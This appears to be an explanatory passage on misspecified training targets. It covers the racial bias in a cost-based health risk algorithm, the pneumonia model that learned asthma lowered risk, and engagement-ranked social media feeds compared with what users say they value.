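US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to decide whom to offer them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these products. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target definition together with the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders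 rarely get.

The algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs. Its training target was total medical spending in the coming year, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. Race was not an input. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

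The sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. As their main measure of need, Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions, using the diagnosis codes in the hospital's records. They also ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme itself on the patients' health. At equal scores, the two groups compared as follows:

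| Comparison at equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Among patients with the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients cost about 4% more than White patients, a difference small enough that Obermeyer and colleagues call the algorithm well calibrated across race. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. This pattern matches the second row of the table of faults, where the suspected fault is the training target.

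As the previous section explained, diagnosis counts may be unreliable because doctors may test some groups less readily than others. If doctors had underdiagnosed Black patients, though, the true difference in illness would be larger than one condition. Laboratory results and vital signs, which do not depend on diagnosis codes, also showed that Black patients were in worse health at equal scores. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of diabetes control, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps imply differences in overall mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

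The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and that some have good reason to distrust doctors. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

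The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with equally sick White patients. On average, Black patients cost more than White patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, and had slightly higher scores, but they were also much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

The problem here was a misspecified objective, not poor data quality. Insurers keep careful records of what they pay, so perfect records would have left the scores much the same. A model that predicts costs accurately will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient as long as the health system spends less on the Black patient.

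Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how many places were at stake. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no algorithm would have in advance, so 46.5% isn't a forecast of what a better target would achieve.

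### Changing only the target

The calibration tests don't rule out the possibility that an algorithm trained on a national dataset may have fit this hospital's Black patients poorly for reasons unrelated to its target. In the fifth step, Obermeyer and colleagues addressed this possibility by training three new models on the hospital's own data. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained all three on a random two-thirds of the data, tested them on the remaining third, and again left race out of the inputs.

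For each model, the table shows the share of each outcome that the top 3% of patients accounted for and the share of those patients who were Black.

| Model trained to predict | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

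Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. In a programme with 1,000 places, that would mean 267 Black patients instead of 141. The experiment isolates the target because nothing else changed. The three models had the same patients, inputs and training procedure, so a sample that left people out or a faulty input would have affected all of them. (The 14.1% is lower than the 17.7% for the commercial algorithm because it comes from a new model, trained only on local patients.)

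The Black share shows that the target matters but not which target is best, because nobody knows what the share ought to be. The other columns help a little. Each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so the fairest comparison between the first and third models is on avoidable costs, which neither was trained on. They capture nearly the same share of those costs, 18.7% and 18.2%. A hospital that switched from total costs to chronic conditions would therefore capture about 40% more of the chronic illness, but about a quarter less of the total costs and slightly less of the avoidable ones.

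An auditor who repeats this experiment should also check the new label, because a count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illness.

The manufacturer repeated the calibration test on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then kept the model's sample, inputs and training process but changed the training target from future cost to an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

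Other fields of medicine offer some support. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) lists a 2021 study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues among studies in which training on the true outcome instead of a proxy improved performance and reduced racial inequity.

Doctors at this hospital did little to correct the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had enrolled patients at random within each percentile of the score. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

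### The case for cost

Obermeyer and colleagues treat the choice of cost as understandable. The programme existed partly to save money, and patients with the highest future costs plausibly have the most to gain from it. Cost is also well measured and already recorded in every insurance claim. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar models.

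Obermeyer and colleagues counter with evidence on how the programmes work. The programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, rather than reducing it across the board. Their main benefit is preventing the sudden deterioration that puts someone in hospital. Even a health system that cared only about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs. One that cared about managing chronic illness could predict the illness directly.

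Whether the target was wrong, and by how much, depends on the programme's purpose. If the hospital's managers wanted the programme to save money while its doctors wanted it to treat the sickest patients, the auditor can run the comparison once for each goal.

Even a perfect measure of need would not fully match the clinical goal. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the health system wants to know who will benefit most from the programme, which is a causal question. The industry turns it into a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But an extra nurse may not help some very sick patients, and none of the three targets in the experiment would identify them.

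### When more predictors make the model worse

The choice of inputs still matters if nobody can collect enough examples of a better label. Developers usually give a model every predictor they have, expecting each one to either help or do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this expectation can be wrong when the target is a proxy.

Suppose a model already uses some predictors $X$, and its developers consider adding another, $Z$. Among people with the same $X$, let $c$ be the amount by which the predicted proxy rises when $Z$ rises by one unit, let $d$ be the amount by which the goal rises, and let $v$ be the variance of $Z$. For a model that is linear in $Z$, a theorem in the paper implies that adding $Z$ changes the expected squared error on the goal by

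$$v\,(c^2 - 2cd)$$

If the proxy differs from the goal only by independent noise, $c$ and $d$ are equal, so the expression is negative and the extra predictor helps. If $c$ is positive and $d$ is less than half of $c$, the expression is positive and the extra predictor does harm, even though it improves the prediction of the proxy. The paper emphasises the simplest case, in which $Z$ is related to the proxy but is either unrelated to the goal or related to it in the opposite direction.

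Including past spending in a model is likely to improve its prediction of future spending but worsen its prediction of need. Suppose that, among equally healthy patients, each extra $1,000 spent last year predicts another $600 of spending next year. Including past spending will improve the prediction of need only if each extra $1,000 also predicts more than $300 of extra needed care. But if one of two equally healthy patients cost far more last year, the most likely difference between them may be that this patient finds it easier to see a doctor.

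The relation can even reverse, so that a feature associated with more of the recorded outcome is associated with less of the true one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Fewer offences lead to the same record there, so this person has probably offended less but is more likely to be arrested again. Similarly, suppose two patients have the same number of recorded diagnoses, but one visits doctors much more often. The frequent visitor has probably had all her illnesses found and will cost more next year, while the other patient may have several undiagnosed illnesses.

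To test the idea in medicine, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, a synthetic version of the hospital records that approximately preserves the relations between variables. They trained two models to predict next year's costs. The complex model used 150 predictors, covering current health, demographics and past spending. The simple model used the 128 that remained without demographics and past spending. They then checked which model better identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

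The simple model dropped 22 predictors at once, including race, so the comparison doesn't show which of them did the harm. It is also a single test on synthetic records. The theorem holds, but to apply it developers must know how a predictor relates to the goal, and they usually don't. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the goal in a small subset of patients. A subset too small to train a model on may still be large enough to choose between two sets of predictors. If the goal can't be measured even in a subset, developers can simulate it under a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the choice changes.

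An auditor can use the same comparison to check a model's target. If removing a group of predictors makes the model worse at predicting its target but better at predicting the measure of the goal, the target does not match the goal. Removing predictors that reflect access to care can fix the mismatch only partly, because the model is still trained to predict costs.

### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

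Sometimes the goal can't be measured independently because it concerns something that didn't happen. Tal argues that this is normal in medicine. Doctors want to know how patients would compare under the same care, or perhaps with no treatment, but the records come from patients whom doctors treated differently depending on how ill they looked, how old they were or what their insurance would cover.

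Let $x$ be a patient's features, let $i$ be a type of care, and let $O(i)$ be the outcome the patient would have under that care. If doctors choose between types of care using only the recorded features, the average outcome in the records is

$$E[O \mid x] = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\, E[O(i) \mid x]$$

A model trained on the records learns a mix of the patient's own risk and doctors' habits, $P(i \mid x)$, the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives care $i$. The doctor wants $E[O(i) \mid x]$, the expected outcome for patients with those characteristics if everyone received the same type of care.

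The best-known example is a case of pneumonia prediction that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 and Tal retells. In the 1990s, a team that included Caruana built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The models were trained to predict death, and a neural network did this well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But one of the readable rules that a simpler algorithm learned from the same data was that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The team asked doctors about this, and the likely explanation was that doctors knew asthma made pneumonia dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked.

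Some invented numbers show how an accurate model can get this backwards:

| Patients with pneumonia | Risk of death under ordinary care | Risk of death under intensive care | Share given intensive care | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 15% | 5% | 90% | 6.0% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |

Patients with asthma are at higher risk under either type of care, but their recorded death rate is lower because most of them get the better care. A hospital that admitted patients in order of predicted risk would send asthma patients home first.

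Perfect data on the declared target, death after pneumonia, would not remove the harm, so the objective was misspecified, even though the records seem to be missing something. Tal sees no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths, and records from every hospital in the country would show the same pattern if doctors everywhere treated asthma with the same caution.

Someone could instead define the target as death under ordinary care. Most of the labels for patients with asthma would then be wrong or missing, and the problem would count as a data-quality failure. This reading is consistent, but it gives the hospital little to act on. Relabelling charts or collecting more of them would not supply the correct labels, because those depend on what would have happened to patients under care they never received. A trial could estimate this by assigning care at random, but, as Tal points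 out, that would mean withholding special treatment from patients with asthma who need it.

A more promising idea is to train the model on features and treatment together, then use it to predict each new patient's outcome with treatment set to "ordinary care". This addresses the doctor's question by changing what the model predicts. However, it works only if doctors chose treatments for reasons that appear in the records. If they sent patients to intensive care because they looked worse in ways nobody wrote down, the estimate will still be wrong.

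Calibration tests don't detect a mismatch between the training target and the clinical goal. The pneumonia model could be perfectly calibrated on deaths, for patients with asthma and for everyone else, and still be dangerous. The auditor can instead compare how much treatment different groups received at equal scores. If patients with asthma who were scored as low-risk spent far more days in intensive care than other patients with the same scores, their low scores probably reflect the treatment. The auditor can also fit a readable model to the same data and show its rules to doctors, which is how the asthma rule was discovered.

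Tal also wants developers of clinical models to report accuracy relative to the outcome doctors care about, with a margin for what they had to assume. He takes the idea from the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore vary the density of the atoms in their clocks, predict the frequency at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that prediction in the clock's stated accuracy. Similarly, developers of a pneumonia model could compare hospitals that send different shares of patients with asthma to intensive care. Tal acknowledged in 2023 that such methods were at an early stage in machine learning.

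### How unsuitable targets get chosen

Developers often know that their target is wrong. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, reviewed papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 that described decision-support tools built on the text of electronic health records. Ten of the 72 papers they found met their criteria. For each one, they worked out what the tool would have to predict to serve its stated clinical goal and who would have to assign the labels, then compared both with what the developers had used.

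Three of the ten fell short, and in all three the developers had said so in their own papers:

- One tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists according to the hospital's official criteria. The historical labels didn't always follow those criteria, and relabelling the records would have taken too long.
- Another was meant to catch depression that doctors miss in patients with cancer. The labels came from diagnoses, so the patients whom doctors had missed appeared as not depressed.
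- A third was meant to recommend the best treatment for lower back pain. The data showed which treatment each patient was referred to, but not whether it worked.

By the definitions used here, only the back pain tool clearly has the wrong target, because even a perfect record of referrals would not show which treatment was best. If the declared targets of the first two tools are the official triage category and depression itself, those tools have bad labels, and correct labels would fix the problem.

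In each case, the developers began with a dataset they already had and treated it as fixed. When it turned out not to support the clinical goal, they pursued other goals that it could support. The triage and depression projects had set out to make decisions both better and faster, and they kept the goal of making them faster. The back pain project measured how much an extra source of data improved predictions, which it could do with any target as long as it stayed the same. All three projects also offered something new to publish.

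Kernahan and colleagues don't object to publishing such work, since other researchers can learn from the obstacles, but they complain that summaries tend to omit the limitation. The back pain paper's abstract describes the model as "suggesting optimal treatments", although the paper explains elsewhere that it can't determine whether the treatments were optimal. Someone auditing a tool should therefore take the training target from the methods section or the code, not the abstract.

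Ten papers on one kind of tool can't show how common the problem is. Kernahan and colleagues could also detect only the mismatches visible in the papers, so three is a minimum for their sample.

Software that speeds up model building could improve or worsen the choice of target. It lets a developer try dozens of targets in an afternoon, but each trial measures only the model's performance, not whether the target is the right one. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how this affects the choice of target. They asked 48 students, all with some training in machine learning, to choose targets for models that would find fellow students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic.

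For each task, the students could choose one of ten survey answers or join two with "or", which made 55 possible targets. The mental health options ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently washing hands". The software trained a model on any target the student tried and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it found. Each student did both tasks, using a different one of four interfaces for each, so 24 students used each interface. One interface gave no recommendations. The other three ranked the targets by sensitivity, by relevance to the goal, or by a combination that favoured targets no other target beat on both measures. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of the target with that of the goal.

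Students chose markedly less relevant targets when the software ranked by sensitivity or gave no recommendations than when it used the combined ranking. The average relevance of their choices was 1.34 and 1.16 standard deviations lower, respectively, but their models had higher sensitivity. Students without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards better-performing ones. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias" and suggest that people pursue whichever objective is quantified.

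There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. The interfaces that showed a relevance score were evaluated on that same score, so their good results are partly circular. When Guo and colleagues instead measured relevance from the students' own judgments, ranking by sensitivity still did worse than the combined ranking, by 0.84 standard deviations, but the disadvantage of having no recommendations was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. They had also arranged the options so that relevant targets performed badly. Clinical teams do face this conflict, for instance when deciding how many hours ahead a sepsis model should predict, but it is not always as stark. Experienced clinicians may also be harder to mislead than students choosing a target for the first time.

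The students rated their final choice as "moderately relevant" to the goal whichever interface they had used, and their satisfaction and confidence didn't differ significantly between interfaces either. An audit that relied on asking developers whether their target suits its purpose would therefore not have separated the good choices from the bad ones.

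## Evidence from recommender systems that engagement differs from what users value

Medical records usually have faults, so it is hard to test a training target separately from the data. This is easier with recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each person sees. Social media companies train them mainly to predict engagement, which covers clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, and their servers log these events automatically and in enormous numbers. If the resulting feed shows people things they don't value, bad record-keeping is an unlikely explanation.

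### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the platform collects candidate posts, many of them from accounts that person follows. For each post, a model predicts the probability that the person will take each of several actions. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. For a user $u$ and a post $i$,

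$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(u,i)$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

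The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X (Twitter's new name) has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
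|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photographs | 10% | 0.2% | 0.102 | 0.154 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 2% | 1% | 0.030 | 0.290 |

If a feed ranks posts by likes and replies, a post that insults someone can rank above a post of photographs. For example, if the insult gets only replies and the photographs get only likes, with ten likes for every reply to the insult, the insult ranks higher once a reply counts for more than ten likes. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants users to see insults.

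In the terms used for clinical models, the goal is to show people what they value, the training target is engagement, and the recorded label is the logged like or reply. Recording error is therefore close to zero. Fitting error could still matter, since a model that predicted engagement badly might show people dull posts for that reason alone. But these models do raise engagement. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement. If users don't value what such a feed shows them, the most likely cause is the choice of engagement as the target.

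Whether this is a data problem or a misspecified objective depends on the system's declared target. In Twitter's published code, the target is engagement, so the objective is misspecified. If the declared target were what people value, likes and replies could be treated as noisy labels for it, and this would be a data problem.

### What Twitter users said about the tweets

A user's feed may be angry because of the accounts they chose to follow rather than the ranking algorithm. Milli and colleagues therefore compared Twitter's ranked feed with the most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, in reverse-chronological order. Users might still choose the angrier tweets themselves if they could, so the team also asked them about their preferences.

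Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed, while the team retrieved the first ten from their chronological feed. The users then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility towards the author's opponents, and how it made them feel about their own side and the other side.

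The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary.

| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
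| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would seem angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. Users would prefer the ranked tweet about 52% of the time overall, but only about 45% if both tweets were political.

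Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection as a whole, so engagement would seem a tolerable proxy to anyone who looked only at the overall figure. The mismatch appears when the political tweets are considered separately, just as a model that is well calibrated across all patients can be wrong for one group.

One of Milli and colleagues' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that a platform would keep whatever brought people back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions. The other results look solid for this sample, and the pattern was the same when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets instead of the readers. But the participants were younger than Twitter's users generally and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). They also had to consider every tweet,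 whereas people normally scroll past many.

The team then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Each user had rated about 20 tweets. The simulation scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, kept the top ten and broke ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and was less partisan and less hostile.

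Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The study also did not detect any improvement over Twitter's ranking in how readers felt about either side. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions they already hold.

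The simulation could choose only from about 20 tweets, roughly half of them supplied by engagement ranking. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more to choose from. Breaking ties differently may also improve the feed. A three-point scale produces many ties, and in a variant of the simulation Milli and colleagues broke them according to whether a tweet attacked the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. It can't lower the feed's total score on stated preference, because it only chooses between tweets that the user rated equally.

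### Users' values and the weight on replies

Epstein and colleagues asked people about their values directly, rather than about single tweets. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how strongly they held each of 19 basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected both their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their ranked "For You" feed. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

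From this, the team estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the ranked feed. They ranked the values by amplification and compared that order with the values' importance to each user, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). Posts in the Following feed matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302, but the average correlation for amplification was −0.150. The algorithm promoted posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted posts that expressed caring and dependability.

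The correlation of −0.150 is weak, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) and still negative for Democrats (−0.199). The evidence is stronger that people choose accounts that suit their values and that the ranking then does not preserve that match.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what users did during the 24 hours after the team collected their feeds:

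| Users' stated values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things in order to argue. A ranking that counts one reply as much as many likes would therefore give a lot of influence to the kind of engagement that reflects users' values least. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a news story about the study, is too broad in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, because the figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

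This explanation is plausible but untested. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the team had value labels for 961 engagement events from 149 people. If replies made up the same share of those events, the figures for replies rest on about 65 events. No one changed the weight on replies to see whether the feed improved. If the explanation is right, X might only need to give replies less weight while still predicting engagement.

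### Changing what people see

Both of these studies observed a company's feed from outside. Other researchers have changed the feed itself and measured the result.

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues used this to compare three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one feed. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate the large platforms, and the second showed the newest posts first. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post a lot, made toxic posts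 less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. After the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

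Because the researchers wrote the engagement ranking themselves, no undisclosed part of a company's system can explain these differences. The experiment shows that ranking by predicted engagement can fill a feed with outrage. But the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so the experiment doesn't show that raising these kinds of engagement reduced users' enjoyment.

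*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on that trade-off, from an experiment that hid toxic posts. The researchers recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and had them install a browser extension. After two weeks of passive recording, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks for a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3, where a score of 0.3 means that roughly three in ten people would call the text toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

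Hiding toxic comments lowered an index of engagement by 0.054 standard deviations, even though a toxic comment is usually defined as one rude or unreasonable enough that it might make people leave a discussion. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites where the extension hid nothing. The average toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

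Hiding any posts might reduce engagement, so the team ran a separate survey experiment in which 4,120 people read posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to click through to the comments, although clicking earned them nothing and took time.

To test whether people valued what they clicked on, the survey also asked how much money they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, as they would if reading it were unpleasant. There was no such difference for a profane post, which people found more entertaining than a milder version. So toxicity clearly attracts clicks, but the evidence that it leaves people worse off is weak. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they kept the engagement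 results in the abstract but no longer mentioned there that engagement and welfare can diverge.

If people engage more with things they don't value, improving a feed should reduce engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether it has to. They invited other researchers to propose new ranking algorithms, had judges pick three, and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the new rankings to participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

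One of the five algorithms promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three added news from credible sources across the political spectrum, or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five algorithms, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The drop is tiny, but US polarisation has risen by only about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. Individually, only the algorithm that added news and the one that also demoted outrage had statistically significant effects.

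Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes benefit society without losing business. The result for X resembles Neth's model, in which the proxy could rise for a while without reducing the other good. It doesn't prove that X's ranking was failing at its assigned task, though, because the published algorithm doesn't add up minutes on the site. Predicted likes and replies are a proxy for time spent, which is itself a proxy for the company's goal.

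Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own summary, suggests that the team did too little user testing, or that more news about the other party is depressing. The algorithm that demoted outrage reduced polarisation with no significant loss in reported experience, so reducing polarisation may not require making users' experience worse. Still, social benefit and user enjoyment are separate goals, and a company that replaced engagement with one of them might do worse on the other.

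### Stated preference as another proxy

Most of this evidence treats what people say as a better guide to what they value than what they do. Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices, which they call revealed preferences, more than stated preferences, because survey respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers may not predict their behaviour and may be what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who says he wants less political anger in his feed, but then spends the evening reading it, may just be giving a respectable answer.

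When engagement and survey answers disagree, at least one of them doesn't match what users value, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The usual case against engagement is that people click and linger by reflex, whereas a survey gives them time to think. For example, a user might dislike toxic posts but be unable to resist reading the comments underneath. Showing her more toxic posts would increase her engagement and make her worse off.

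The survey by Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team is useful because it doesn't rely on opinions alone. Clicking on the comments and naming a price for reading more posts are both choices with something at stake, and naming a price is the more deliberate one. For the hateful post, the two choices seem to point in different directions, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Such a difference would be hard to explain as respondents trying to look respectable.

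Using stated preferences in ranking can also benefit platforms. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies already use predictions of users' survey answers in ranking and that this can improve retention. If survey answers help predict whether people come back, they contain information that clicks don't. But survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, so companies find them harder to predict and still rank mainly by engagement.

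Even so, every measure of what people value has faults. Users asked whether they want to see "tweets like this one" must choose among three answers to a question they would never normally consider, about a tweet taken out of its conversation. Self-reported values are broader but less directly related to the feed. A person who values caring above security may still want to read about threats to security, so a low correlation between her values and her feed doesn't prove that the feed serves her badly. The differences between these measures may partly explain why Milli's participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall while amplification conflicted with users' values on Epstein's measure, although the studies were also more than a year apart and used different samples.

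*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets people set a weight on each of Schwartz's values and ranks their feed accordingly. In two controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, these feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones, which confirms that the two objectives select different posts. The experiments can't show that the new feeds are better for people, because the system selected posts for their match with the values people had entered. Epstein himself warns in Stanford's story that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes.

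In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), hiding toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks made people's mental health worse. Among 664 desktop users, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so the harm didn't come just from seeing fewer posts. People whose toxic posts were hidden also reported more loneliness, perhaps because they had been learning what friends and political allies were talking about from those people's rude posts.

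This is one experiment, and the researchers call its result contrary to basic intuition. The much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant effect on well-being, although it mostly promoted posts instead of hiding them. But if the experiment's result holds, a feed designed around people's dislike of toxic posts could harm some users, and engagement would have been the better guide to their health in this case.

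Obermeyer and colleagues checked their diagnosis counts against laboratory results and the two agreed, but measures of what social media users value agree less closely with each other. Engagement differs from each of these measures in some cases, which is enough to show that it isn't the same as what users value. But a company that switched to stated preference would still be training on a proxy, and would need to check it against enjoyment, health and effects on other people.

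### A gap at one time

None of these designs shows whether the gap between engagement and value grows. Milli and colleagues captured each feed at one moment, and Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds once and followed engagement for a day. Such data can't distinguish a gap that has stayed the same since the company chose its weights from one that widens every month.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the gap between engagement and what users value might widen through a cycle in which users reply to posts that offend them and the algorithm then shows them more, but they say that future work must test this. Stanford University's story presents it as established that a feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at interpreting their behaviour. On Bluesky, the excess of outrage and political content roughly doubled during the experiment, but the increase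 came after a presidential election, which could have changed what people posted and responded to without any change in how the algorithm worked.

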